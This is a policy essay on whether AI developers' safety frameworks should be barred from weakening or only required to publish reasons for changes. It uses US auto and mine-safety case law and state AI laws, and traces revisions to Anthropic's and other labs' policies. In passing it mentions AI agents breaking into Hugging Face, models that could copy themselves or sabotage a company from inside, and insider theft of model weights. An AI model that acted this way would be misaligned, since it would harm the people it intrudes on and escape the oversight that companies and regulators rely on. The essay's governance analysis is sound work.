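Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI, describe three options Anthropic had for its pause commitment. It could keep the commitment and honour it, but fall behind. It could keep the commitment and rely on the escape clause, but this would give it an incentive to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment openly, explain why, and introduce other measures. They prefer the last option because they consider it the most honest, since they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

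They also acknowledge two losses. The old commitment made it more embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, and an actual pause would have been a credible signal of danger. They doubt that a report admitting unacceptable risk while justifying a release would provoke the same reaction.

The incentive that Williams and Freund object to in the second option remains, since Anthropic can still justify continuing by arguing that its models add relatively little risk. The procedure around that argument has improved and now includes published reasoning and approval by the board and the trust. But the company could have added the same procedure to the old escape clause and kept the pause commitment, a fourth option that Williams and Freund don't consider.

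Karnofsky does discuss a similar option, leaving the old policy in place until Anthropic had to invoke the clause. He thinks this would have left staff with two incompatible plans, one built around achievable goals and the other around whatever would make the risk very low. He also fears that invoking the clause would alarm nobody and teach other companies that they could scrap a promise once it became inconvenient. He would rather revise early and on principle. This addresses Greenblatt's complaint about last-minute changes, but it doesn't show that the early revision had to remove the commitment.

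### Would companies promise less?

A non-regression requirement meant to preserve strong commitments could also lead companies to make fewer of them. If a company knows that it can never retreat from a commitment, it may decide not to make one, or make it so vague that it can hardly be broken.

Anthropic's recent choices fit this prediction. Karnofsky had not expected people to treat the early RSP as hard commitments that would be very difficult to change. After seeing the effects, he wanted fewer commitments in areas the company didn't understand well. For example, Anthropic intends to start regular outside reviews of its risk reports as soon as possible, but the policy requires a review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or when the trust requests one. Karnofsky preferred committing too late to risking a commitment the company would regret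 if no suitable reviewer was available.

This is one company's experience, described by someone who wanted the change, and no law prevented Anthropic from revising its policy. Criticism alone may have made it cautious. Anthropic could also have chosen lighter commitments because they are easier to keep. GovAI lists further promises that Anthropic could have managed, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for models above a set capability level.

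No study seems to have directly tested whether bans on weakening deter new commitments, in AI or elsewhere. The closest evidence is Mitchell and Munro's count of states with a non-regression clause in a treaty. Those states were evidently willing to sign, but most of the clauses are hard to enforce. The count also doesn't show whether governments later passed fewer or weaker environmental laws because they couldn't easily reverse them. A direct test would need to compare the later promises of similar governments or companies with and without such a clause.

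Anthropic has itself made at least one non-regression promise. For models that could help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, version 3.4 says the details of its safeguards may change but that the company "will maintain equally or more robust measures over time". Anthropic already had these safeguards in place and knew what maintaining them involved. It makes no such promise about protection against state-backed attackers, which it hasn't yet built. If other companies think the same way, a non-regression requirement limited to safeguards already in use would deter fewer new commitments than one that also covered plans for future models, but the narrower requirement would not have preserved the pause commitment.

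## The case for requiring published reasons only

A duty to publish reasons is a middle position that lets a company or regulator lower protection, as long as it publicly admits the loss and gives reasons that others can check. Under such a duty, Anthropic could still have dropped its pause commitment if it had met those conditions.

Requiring only published reasons also makes it easier for companies to be honest. A company that must prove its new rules are equally protective is tempted to present a real loss of protection as a fair exchange. If it only has to explain the change, it can admit the loss. But the value of this requirement depends heavily on what counts as a reason and who can check it. US courts have dealt with both questions for decades, because federal agencies often change their rules.

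### Airbags and seat belts

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a US court can set aside an agency's rule if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The same test applies when the agency withdraws a rule. A leading case is the Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm* (1983), which concerned a safety standard for cars.

The Department of Transportation first required seat belts in 1967, but too few people wore them. So in 1977 it ordered manufacturers to install passive restraints, which protect people without any action on their part, starting with large cars in the 1982 model year. Manufacturers could use either airbags or automatic belts that stay attached to the car door. The department's safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

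NHTSA withdrew the requirement in 1981, after a new Secretary of Transportation reopened the question because the car industry was struggling. The agency still thought the technology worked. It had expected airbags in 60 per cent of new cars, but manufacturers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99 per cent. Owners could easily detach most of these belts and leave them off. NHTSA concluded that it could no longer count on a significant increase in belt use, and that about $1 billion was too much to spend on such an uncertain benefit.

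The car insurer State Farm and an association of insurers challenged the decision. All nine justices agreed that NHTSA should have explained why it didn't simply require airbags. The problem with detachable belts was a reason to stop accepting them, but it didn't explain why the agency had given up on automatic protection altogether. In court, the car manufacturers offered other reasons, such as the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars. The Court refused to consider those reasons because NHTSA hadn't relied on them when it made the decision.

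Five justices also found NHTSA's reasoning about detachable belts inadequate because it had overlooked inertia. Someone has to fasten an ordinary belt on every trip, but an automatic belt, once reattached, keeps working until someone detaches it again. The other four justices thought the agency had explained this part of its decision well enough.

The majority accepted that an agency may withdraw a safety rule because it seriously doubts that the rule will work. But the agency can't just cite "substantial uncertainty". It must explain the evidence it has and, in general, why it is withdrawing the rule before looking for more. This requirement would be useful to apply to AI companies, which often don't know how well their safeguards work. A developer that dropped a safeguard because of such doubts would have to publish what its tests had found and explain why it hadn't tested further.

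The Court did not require NHTSA to prove that people would be equally safe without the rule. Justice Rehnquist, who wrote for the four partial dissenters, pointed out that the agency could still withdraw the whole standard if it gave a rational explanation. But according to a later Justice Department brief, the department adopted a new standard that required passive restraints in all new cars, with a four-year phase-in from September 1986. Having to explain itself may have changed the department's mind, though the sequence of events doesn't prove it did. The insurers' victory also didn't bring the protection back quickly, since the old rule had been due to apply to large cars from September 1982, four years before the new phase-in began.

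### When an agency changes its mind

After the airbag case, some lower courts required more of agencies that reversed a policy. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, required an agency to explain why its new rule served the underlying statute "as well as or better than the old rule". For a safety statute, this came close to a non-regression requirement.

The Supreme Court rejected that test by five votes to four in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2009). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had long tolerated isolated swear words on television when the speaker did not mean them literally. In 2004 it announced that even one such word could violate the ban on indecent broadcasts. It then applied the new policy to two live awards shows that Fox had aired in 2002 and 2003, though it imposed no penalty. The Second Circuit found the FCC's explanation inadequate, but the Supreme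 Court reversed.

The FCC had made its policy stricter, while NHTSA had removed a protection. But the Court saw no basis in the Administrative Procedure Act for reviewing policy changes more strictly than new policies. An agency must show that it knows it is changing its position, and it must have good reasons for the new policy. It doesn't have to convince a court that these reasons are better than those for the old one. The agency only has to believe the new policy is better, and the Court takes a deliberate change as sufficient evidence of that belief.

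The Court requires a fuller explanation in some cases. If a new policy rests on factual findings that contradict the earlier ones, the agency must explain why it is disregarding the earlier findings. It must also take account of any serious reliance on the old policy. An AI company would likewise have to address the reliance of legislators who built laws around its framework, but it could still change the framework.

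Anthropic said it dropped its sixfold buffer because its tests couldn't support such a precise figure. That explanation would probably satisfy the rule about earlier findings. It is a good reason to abandon the number, but it doesn't prove that people are as safe without the buffer.

*Fox* also shows how a duty to give reasons can work when some effects can't be measured. The FCC had no data on how much a single swear word harms children, and the Court thought it unreasonable to demand a controlled study that deliberately exposed some children to indecent broadcasts. It contrasted this with the airbag case, where the agency could readily have obtained data. An AI developer can't measure how many catastrophes a safeguard has prevented, but it can run an old test and its replacement on the same model. A duty to give reasons could require the developer to publish both test results without requiring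 an estimate of catastrophes prevented.

Congress can still impose a stricter test on a particular agency, as it did with the Mine Act's no-less-protection standard, which the agency had to meet in *United Steel v. MSHA*.

### California's duty to publish a justification

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to "clearly and conspicuously publish" the new framework and "a justification for that modification within 30 days". This requirement applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must also review their frameworks at least once a year.

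The 30 days appear to start when the company makes the change. If so, a weaker framework can apply for a month before the public learns why. NHTSA had to work in the opposite order. It proposed withdrawing the passive restraint rule, took written comments and held public hearings before making its final decision.

SB 53 doesn't define a material modification. California's Attorney General can seek a penalty if a developer fails to publish a justification, but the statute gives no official the power to reject a weak one. This fits the bill's general approach. According to a State Assembly analysis, an earlier version set no particular standards for developers' safety plans and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

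False reasons are riskier for a company than weak ones. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. Suppose a company drops its outside testing after the testers found serious flaws. It may have broken the law if it claims that they never found anything, but it has probably complied if it admits that they found flaws and explains that fixing them took too long.

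Outsiders get some evidence to check a justification. A large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators before or when it releases a new model. If a company relaxes a safeguard because it considers its models harmless, a later assessment may provide evidence that they are not. But the company writes the summaries, and it may redact its documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and must keep the full version for five years. Readers may therefore know that evidence for a change exists but be unable to judge it.

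### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act originally differed more from California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). She had complained that the original bill's obligations were broad and not specific enough. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes the amended act as closely tracking SB 53 in many respects, with a few important differences.

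Because the amendments align the two laws, New York probably also requires a company that revises its framework to publish the new text with a justification. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that the laws also use the same revenue threshold for large developers. A company could therefore probably publish one explanation for both states.

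The more important difference for revisions is that New York has a regulator that can add detail to the law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has a rulemaking section, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Financial Services has broad authority to make rules and enforce the Act. The department might require a company to publish the test results behind a change. Rejecting the company's reasons would go much further, because the department would then decide which frameworks are good enough. Hochul's amendments moved the law towards California's disclosure model, which leaves that decision to the company. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

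The EU's code of practice requires companies that sign its safety chapter to explain changes to their safety frameworks, and it also sets a standard for the frameworks themselves. According to the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, these companies commit to creating, implementing and updating a "state-of-the-art" framework meant to keep the most serious risks from their models acceptable. A company whose framework has fallen behind the state of the art therefore doesn't meet this commitment, even if its changelog explains the changes well.

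METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) uses an imaginary company to show developers what complying with the code might look like. The company reassesses its framework at least once a year, and when material changes could make the framework inadequate or stop the company from following it. The example includes a changelog, but the company commits to publishing only summaries of the framework, and only as necessary, so outsiders might not see every reason in full.

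The EU's AI Office, which oversees the code, is therefore better placed than the public to check a revision. It could also object that the revised framework is no longer state of the art, whatever reasons the company gives. Checking revisions should be manageable, since the experts who chaired the drafting assumed, in their remarks on artificialintelligenceact.eu, that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the obligations for the riskiest models. But the state of the art changes, and if every leading developer dropped the same safeguard, it might be hard to argue that the safeguard was still part of it.

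A signatory can also withdraw from the code at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The AI Act's obligations would still apply, but the company would have to demonstrate compliance another way.

### When the honest reason is a bad one

The main criticism of requiring only reasons is that a company can comply by being frank about lowering protection. Suppose a developer stops using outside testers before release and publishes this justification: "Outside testing delayed our last model by six weeks, and our competitors don't do it." If this is true, the company has complied with SB 53. People may be less safe, but the explanation gives nobody a right to have the testing restored.

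A federal agency could not rely on such a reason so easily. When NHTSA cited the cost of passive restraints, the Supreme Court reminded it that Congress had intended safety to be the most important consideration under the statute. A court reviewing an agency's reasons can ask whether they serve the purpose the legislature set. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it approaches catastrophic risk, but sets no level of safety that the framework must achieve. The closest it comes is the legislature's finding that collective safety depends partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". If California required justifications to meet that standard, an official would have grounds to reject the justification about the six-week delay.

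The AI laws also lack the airbag case's rule that an agency's decision must be judged on the agency's own reasons. For example, Karnofsky explained in a personal post why Anthropic hadn't simply kept its old policy and escape clause. If Anthropic were a federal agency, a court couldn't rely on that explanation unless the agency had adopted it. SB 53 doesn't require a company to discuss alternatives.

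### Who would respond to the reasons?

Defenders of the middle position can reply that publishing a bad reason has consequences. Legislators may decide that voluntary frameworks aren't working and write stricter rules. Customers may choose another supplier, and employees may object or leave. None of them can respond properly to a change they don't know about, or to one the company has disguised as an improvement.

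This reply works best for legislators, because they can replace a company's promise with a binding rule. If a company admits that it can't keep a safeguard because of competition, legislators can use that as evidence for requiring the safeguard of every competitor. But legislators act slowly, and public pressure doesn't always favour safety. In the early 1970s, US regulators let manufacturers avoid passive restraints by fitting a device that stopped a car from starting unless the occupants had fastened their belts. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress prohibited regulators from requiring it or accepting it as a way to comply.

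Customers are less reliable. A bank might avoid a developer with poor security because the bank's own data is at risk. It has less reason to care whether the developer has relaxed its defences against biological weapons, since most of the victims of an attack would be other people. Some customers may even prefer a model with fewer restrictions.

Employees know more than either group, and SB 53 legally protects some of them. A developer may not retaliate against staff responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to report a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, to the authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But lowering a safeguard and openly justifying it doesn't violate the Act, so an employee who thinks the revision is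 a mistake would need evidence that it had created a specific and substantial danger, which is hard to find before something goes wrong.

In the airbag case, State Farm had money at stake because insurers pay for road injuries, and federal law allowed it to challenge NHTSA's reasons in court. Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can seek civil penalties, and only for violations, which don't include giving a poor justification. Letting outsiders contest the reasons would bring the duty closer to its administrative model, as would publishing them before the change takes effect, which Cotton-Barratt suggested when he proposed a comment period. Neither step would oblige the company to preserve the old level of protection.

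California's SB 53 does contain an equivalence test, but it applies to incident reporting. Developers may report safety incidents under a federal scheme instead of the state's if California's Office of Emergency Services has approved it. The office can approve a scheme only if the federal requirements are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and it must withdraw its approval if that stops being true. Reporting duties are fairly easy to compare. For example, a federal deadline of 30 days would be looser than California's usual 15. The legislature had no such simple way to compare an outside test with an internal one, and it asked only for a justification when developers change their safety frameworks.

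## What AI companies' revisions have changed

Whether published reasons are enough depends partly on how companies have revised their frameworks when free to do so. Anthropic's record is the easiest to follow because the company has issued nine versions of its RSP since September 2023 and logs the changes. The revisions that weakened the policy fall into four kinds, which differ in when people could lose protection.

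| Kind of change | Example from Anthropic's policy | When protection could fall |
|---|---|---|
| A safeguard in force lowered | Anthropic drops a commitment to protect its current models from imitation (October 2024) | At once |
| A future safeguard withdrawn | Anthropic stops promising security against state-backed thieves (February 2026) | When a model becomes dangerous enough to need it |
| A condition made explicit | Anthropic says it will adopt its strongest safeguards only if rivals do too or if it has a clear lead (February 2026) | When neither condition holds |
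| A requirement replaced by disclosure | Anthropic reports on the risks of AI that automates research, where it once had to show they were acceptable (February 2026) | When a report describes a risk that nobody has to fix |

One revision can combine several kinds, and companies often add new safeguards at the same time.

### Anthropic's changes before 2026

Anthropic sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Each level includes some measures to prevent theft of a model and others to prevent its misuse. In 2024 the company kept its models under ASL-2 and was preparing ASL-3, a stricter level, for models that could help people with basic training make weapons.

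In October 2024, Anthropic weakened a safeguard that was already in force when it issued version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The ASL-2 security standard had included a commitment to protect models against scaled attacks and distillation attacks, in which someone trains an imitation on a model's answers. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company removed this commitment because no model stored under ASL-2 had yet reached a potentially harmful level of ability. If that was correct, an imitator would have gained little that could cause a catastrophe, and the loss of protection was small.

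In October 2024, Anthropic removed an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards from its policy. The original policy required ASL-3 safeguards for a model that could copy itself to other computers and keep itself running. Under the revised policy, such a model would prompt only further testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic had decided that the ability did not call for ASL-3 at the level it had first considered. The company also added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development.

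Version 2.0 also made later weakening harder to detect. The original policy, for example, required staff to use 1 per cent of computing power to draw out a model's full abilities in tests, while the new one required them to match the effort an attacker would probably make. An auditor could check the old rule against the company's computing records, but would need judgement to apply the new one. Anthropic likewise replaced its list of specific ASL-3 safeguards with general standards they had to meet.

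Some of these changes may not have affected what Anthropic did. When it dropped its sixfold buffer, Anthropic admitted that staff had not designed the tests in one domain to establish that buffer, so the revision brought the text into line with practice. Comparing the two texts would show a weaker commitment, even though the company's conduct may not have changed.

In version 2.1 of its safety policy, released in March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define its tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It also added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes.

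### The May 2025 security change

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard by rewriting a footnote. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign government. The new footnote excluded all state-compromised insiders, as well as "sophisticated insiders", a term that covered any employee with access to systems that process model weights. The standard no longer required Anthropic to be able to stop such an employee from stealing a model. Eight days later, the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3.

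Anthropic gave separate reasons for weapons and for AI research. For weapons, it worried mainly that large numbers of people would get access to an unguarded model, and it thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak that works on any question than through theft of the model's weights. It added that relatively few employees might be capable of such a theft. For AI research, it worried about a model sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't usually require anyone to steal the weights.

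Both reasons are open to question. A criminal group that takes over an employee's account gains that employee's access, so weaker protection against insiders can also mean weaker protection against outsiders. A stolen model that could do a researcher's work could also speed up a less careful developer. How much protection was lost depends on how many employees had the relevant access, which outsiders could not establish at the time.

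This change falls between two of the four kinds. It formally weakened a future safeguard, because Anthropic had not yet announced that ASL-3 was in effect. But Anthropic made that announcement only eight days later, and it never released a model under the stricter text. A non-regression requirement that protected only safeguards in force would have allowed this revision, even though it affected the next model.

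### What version 3.0 removed

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened with a promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, omitted it. In the same week, the Pentagon threatened to cancel a $200 million contract unless Anthropic relaxed other restrictions on its AI, but Duffy and Eadicicco found no clear link between the threat and the policy change in their CNN report, *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*.

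How much Anthropic gave up depends on how one reads its earlier commitments. GovAI considers them all conditional in principle because of the old competitor clause. On that reading, Anthropic partly made an existing condition explicit. But it also reversed the default, which now favours the weaker safeguard rather than the stronger one when nobody knows what rivals are doing.

GovAI also finds it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet the commitments it still makes unconditionally. Version 3.1, from April 2026, only confirmed that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate.

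Anthropic no longer commits itself to the strongest security it had planned. Its old ASL-4 security standard corresponded to Security Level 4 on a scale developed by RAND, a US research institute, and would have protected model weights from theft by state-level attackers. Since version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic has only recommended this level for the industry as a whole. This weakened its commitments, but it is hard to measure by how much because, according to GovAI, Anthropic had never clearly defined its ASL-4 standards.

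Version 3.0 also dropped the entry-level researcher threshold and the requirement to write an explanation, called an affirmative case, if a model crossed it. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had found it hard to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. The timing fits the argument that companies weaken promises when those promises begin to constrain them, although Anthropic had been working on the rewrite for a year.

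Anthropic's switch from affirmative cases to risk reports is the clearest example of a company replacing a requirement with disclosure. In an affirmative case, Anthropic had to explain how it had brought the risk down to an acceptable level. The new risk reports may include some of the same analysis, but in them Anthropic can conclude that a risk is unacceptably high and still defend a release.

Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of dangers and dropped references to cyberattacks, which had never been a formal category. Anthropic did not explain these changes in the policy. GovAI suggests that Anthropic may now consider these risks unlikely to end in catastrophe.

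### What version 3.0 kept and added

Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors do. These protections include classifiers, which are programs that screen prompts and answers for dangerous content, limits on who can bypass the classifiers, rewards for people who find jailbreaks, and security controls. Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) gives this promise a fairly concrete baseline by requiring classifiers at least as robust as the first ones Anthropic used for the purpose. However, the promise covers only chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic could apparently stop screening for help with nuclear weapons without breaking the RSP, though its other rules might prevent this.

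Anthropic kept procedures such as making a senior employee responsible for the policy, giving staff an anonymous channel to report violations, and having a yearly outside review. The reviewers check whether the company followed its own procedures but don't judge whether its models are safe.

The most substantial addition is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Each report describes how the company's models could cause a catastrophe, the evidence about their abilities, the safeguards and the remaining risk. It must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Risk Reports can cover models that only Anthropic's staff use, which matters because a model can be dangerous before its release. GovAI wrote in early 2026 that no other leading developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

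Version 3.4 also contains something close to a non-regression requirement for the safeguards described in these reports. Anthropic must keep to its description or report noteworthy departures from it, and should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk. This covers the company's practices, including details that aren't in the RSP. But Anthropic decides which increases are significant, and it would still comply if it made a strong attempt and failed.

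The second new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security, safeguards, policy and alignment (making models behave as intended). Anthropic calls them public goals, not hard commitments. It may change them, but says it will strive not to make them less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them. By April 2026, Anthropic had launched a set of experimental security projects, and it replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals for the projects.

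Finally, Anthropic promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is much better than its own and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor. Anthropic doesn't have to delay a model while it catches up. GovAI values the promise because it could encourage companies to compete on safety.

### Revisions since February 2026

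Anthropic revised the RSP four more times by July 2026. Some changes strengthened outside scrutiny. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose when it had removed material from a public report.

Version 3.4 also slightly weakened a safeguard. Anthropic had been sharing complete Risk Reports with all staff who held regular clearance, but now it only has to share them with at least 200 employees. Everyone else with clearance sees a version with small cuts. The company wanted to protect very sensitive information as it grew. But the policy depends on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version leaves out too much, and a smaller group may be less likely to include someone who will.

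The threshold for automated AI research has changed most often. Version 3.0 set it at a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. In version 3.1, Anthropic explained that it meant the progress of AI itself, not the productivity of its researchers, which could double without doubling progress. In version 3.4, it decided that steady or slowing overall progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools, such as if it would have fallen by half but the tools kept it constant. Anthropic chose this rule because it wants to detect progress that keeps accelerating because each advance speeds up the next.

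Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* describes changes to the RSP since the previous report, including changes to this threshold. Readers can follow what changed, but it is harder to tell whether the revisions made the threshold stricter or looser overall, because Anthropic was also still working out what it wanted to measure.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's main revision so far is version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025. METR records that OpenAI rated its models o1-preview and o1-mini "medium" on the previous scale. Version 2 defines only High and Critical levels. Removing a lower level matters to safety only if safeguards or public reports depended on it.

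The competitor clause in version 2 is more important. If readers should always have understood that OpenAI's promises depended on its rivals, the clause only makes that condition explicit. Otherwise, OpenAI added a new condition, which weakens the promises more.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, the month after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The first evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity emerged around the same time, so OpenAI was planning to change its rules just as their strictest part was starting to apply. Supporters of a non-regression requirement would expect OpenAI to weaken its rules in this situation, but the break-in also gave it a strong reason to make them stricter. The announcement alone doesn't show which it will do.

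Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, automated research, and models that manipulate people or pursue goals of their own. Meta's framework concentrates on cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta says it will stop development if a model reaches the framework's critical threshold and the company can't reduce the risk.

The wording of a threshold can allow protection to fall without any revision. Meta considers how far its model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out an attack. If another company releases a model that gives the same help, Meta's model no longer does so uniquely, and Meta could conclude that it needs fewer safeguards. OpenAI avoids this problem in its High threshold for biological and chemical weapons by comparing its model with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares the expected harm with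 a world without generative AI. Neither baseline changes when a competitor releases something dangerous, so changing either one would require revising the text.

### Did four companies weaken their pause commitments?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for action against catastrophic AI risks, published a new edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the index's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

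Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. They relied largely on public policies, research and company disclosures, and used a survey to fill gaps. The four companies accused of weakening their commitments answered the survey, so the missing answers from Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral don't undermine this finding.

A more important limit is that the institute has long argued for aggressive action on AI risk, and several reviewers share its concerns. Another is that "weakened or eliminated" covers everything from adding a condition to withdrawing a commitment completely. In December 2025, METR still found conditions for halting both development and deployment in all four companies' frameworks, so any company that had changed its commitment by then had weakened it without removing every such condition. Anthropic made its largest change two months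 later.

The reviewers' overall grades don't measure how much protection was lost, because a company can rise in the ranking by publishing more or testing better even while it weakens its commitments. Anthropic came first with a C+, and Meta rose from sixth to fourth, although the reviewers criticised both for weakening their pause commitments.

GovAI judged version 3.0 more favourably, finding that Anthropic "is not lowering any of its existing mitigations". This is compatible with the index because GovAI was describing Anthropic's existing protections, while the reviewers were describing companies' promises about future action. GovAI accepts that version 3.0 weakened Anthropic's commitment to stronger safeguards in future, and says that dropping the pause commitment makes the company more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks.

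GovAI's finding also applies only to version 3.0. It doesn't cover the security commitment that Anthropic dropped in October 2024, the insiders it excluded in May 2025, or the narrower sharing of Risk Reports since July 2026. Each of these changes was smaller than the loss of the pause commitment, but two of them weakened requirements already in force.

### When a future safeguard falls due

On 10 November 2026, less than nine months after publishing version 3.0, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus for investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, one of the dangers it had planned for. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

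Anthropic based the decision on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. It did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, but it called that assessment uncertain.

Anthropic's 2025 policy treated a dramatic acceleration of AI progress as a reason to go beyond ASL-3. Version 3.4 of its policy instead requires the company to carry out ambitious security research, record and analyse all critical AI development work, test its models' behaviour systematically, and report the results with outside review. It still recommends protection against state-backed thieves, but the company says it can't commit to following that recommendation alone. The new policy may therefore provide less security at this threshold than the old one led people to expect. However, the old duty might not have applied yet, because it depended on what an actual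 model could do.

The episode also tests how well disclosure can replace a requirement. In August, Anthropic's public Risk Report said that early indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2" (the threshold was a doubling). METR saw the complete report and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97, according to Zinner. That is consistent with the public statement, but readers of the public report could not tell how close Anthropic was to the threshold. METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned against that view.

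Outside review therefore revealed an important fact that the company's own report had obscured. It could not do the same for the November decision because Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from discussing forecasts for future models. The decision rests in large part on those forecasts, and the prospectus doesn't specify the models or how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them.

Anthropic's practice has become stricter than its policy in some respects. The company has delayed its next model's early training, which gives it time to improve security and alignment, and it will extend the delay beyond January 2027 if those improvements are insufficient. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and begun to require specially restricted computers for its most sensitive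 models. It is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new leading model for research to make the next generation more capable.

Version 3.4 includes none of these steps, although Amodei hopes to formalise them over time. Until then, Anthropic could end them without revising the RSP, and a non-regression requirement based on the policy's text would not prevent that. A requirement based on actual practice would cover them, but it could also discourage a company from trying a measure like the 14-day wait before knowing whether it works.

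## How courts judged rewritten mine safety rules

US mine regulators have to prove that a rewritten rule leaves miners as safe as before, and courts have reviewed their attempts since the 1980s. No law required Anthropic or OpenAI to prove the same about their revisions. The mining cases are useful for AI because most of them depend on comparisons that nobody can reduce to a number. Judges have had to consider, for example, whether miners are as safe when an automatic monitor and a weekly visit replace a daily inspection.

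The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), part of the Department of Labor, writes mine safety rules. Under § 811(a)(9) of the Mine Act, no mandatory standard it issues "shall reduce the protection afforded miners by an existing mandatory health or safety standard". Unions and mining associations can challenge a new standard in a federal appeals court. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, issued the main decisions on this clause and has also interpreted a similar test for exempting a single mine from a standard.

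### Roof supports

When MSHA rewrote its rules on roof support in 1988, roof falls caused almost half of all deaths in underground coal mines. The United Mine Workers challenged the new rules on roof bolts, which hold the overhead rock in place, and on removing roof supports safely. The D.C. Circuit decided the challenge in *United Mine Workers of America, International Union v. Dole* (1989).

The court first had to decide whether the old system set a baseline. Under that system, each operator wrote a roof control plan for its mine, and an MSHA district manager had to approve it. MSHA had published criteria that the plans "should" meet. The agency argued that these were only advisory, so the new mandatory rules were necessarily an improvement. The court disagreed. An operator could replace any single criterion, but a manager could approve the plan only if it protected miners at least as well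 as the criteria did, so the baseline was the level of protection that the criteria set.

The court then read the clause strictly. It said Congress had allowed no reduction in safety at all, "regardless of the benefits accruing to improved efficiency", so a new standard could not just strike a reasonable balance between safety and efficient mining. For example, MSHA could not adopt a new bolting rule that would save operators $10 million a year but leave miners very slightly less safe.

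The union wanted the court to find that the 1988 rules reduced protection. The judges declined to compare the old and new rules themselves, because Congress had given that job to MSHA, and asked only whether the agency had done it. MSHA had described the safety features of the new rules but had said almost nothing about how protective the old ones were, and it hadn't mentioned § 811(a)(9). The court therefore held the rules on roof bolts and support removal invalid.

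The judges leaned towards making MSHA start again, or at least reopen the record, because the agency had never invited comments on how the old and new rules compared. But operators had probably removed roof-bolt provisions from their individual plans once the new rules covered roof bolts, and annulling the rules would have meant amending many or all of those plans. The court therefore asked for further briefs before deciding whether to leave the rules in force while MSHA corrected its mistake.

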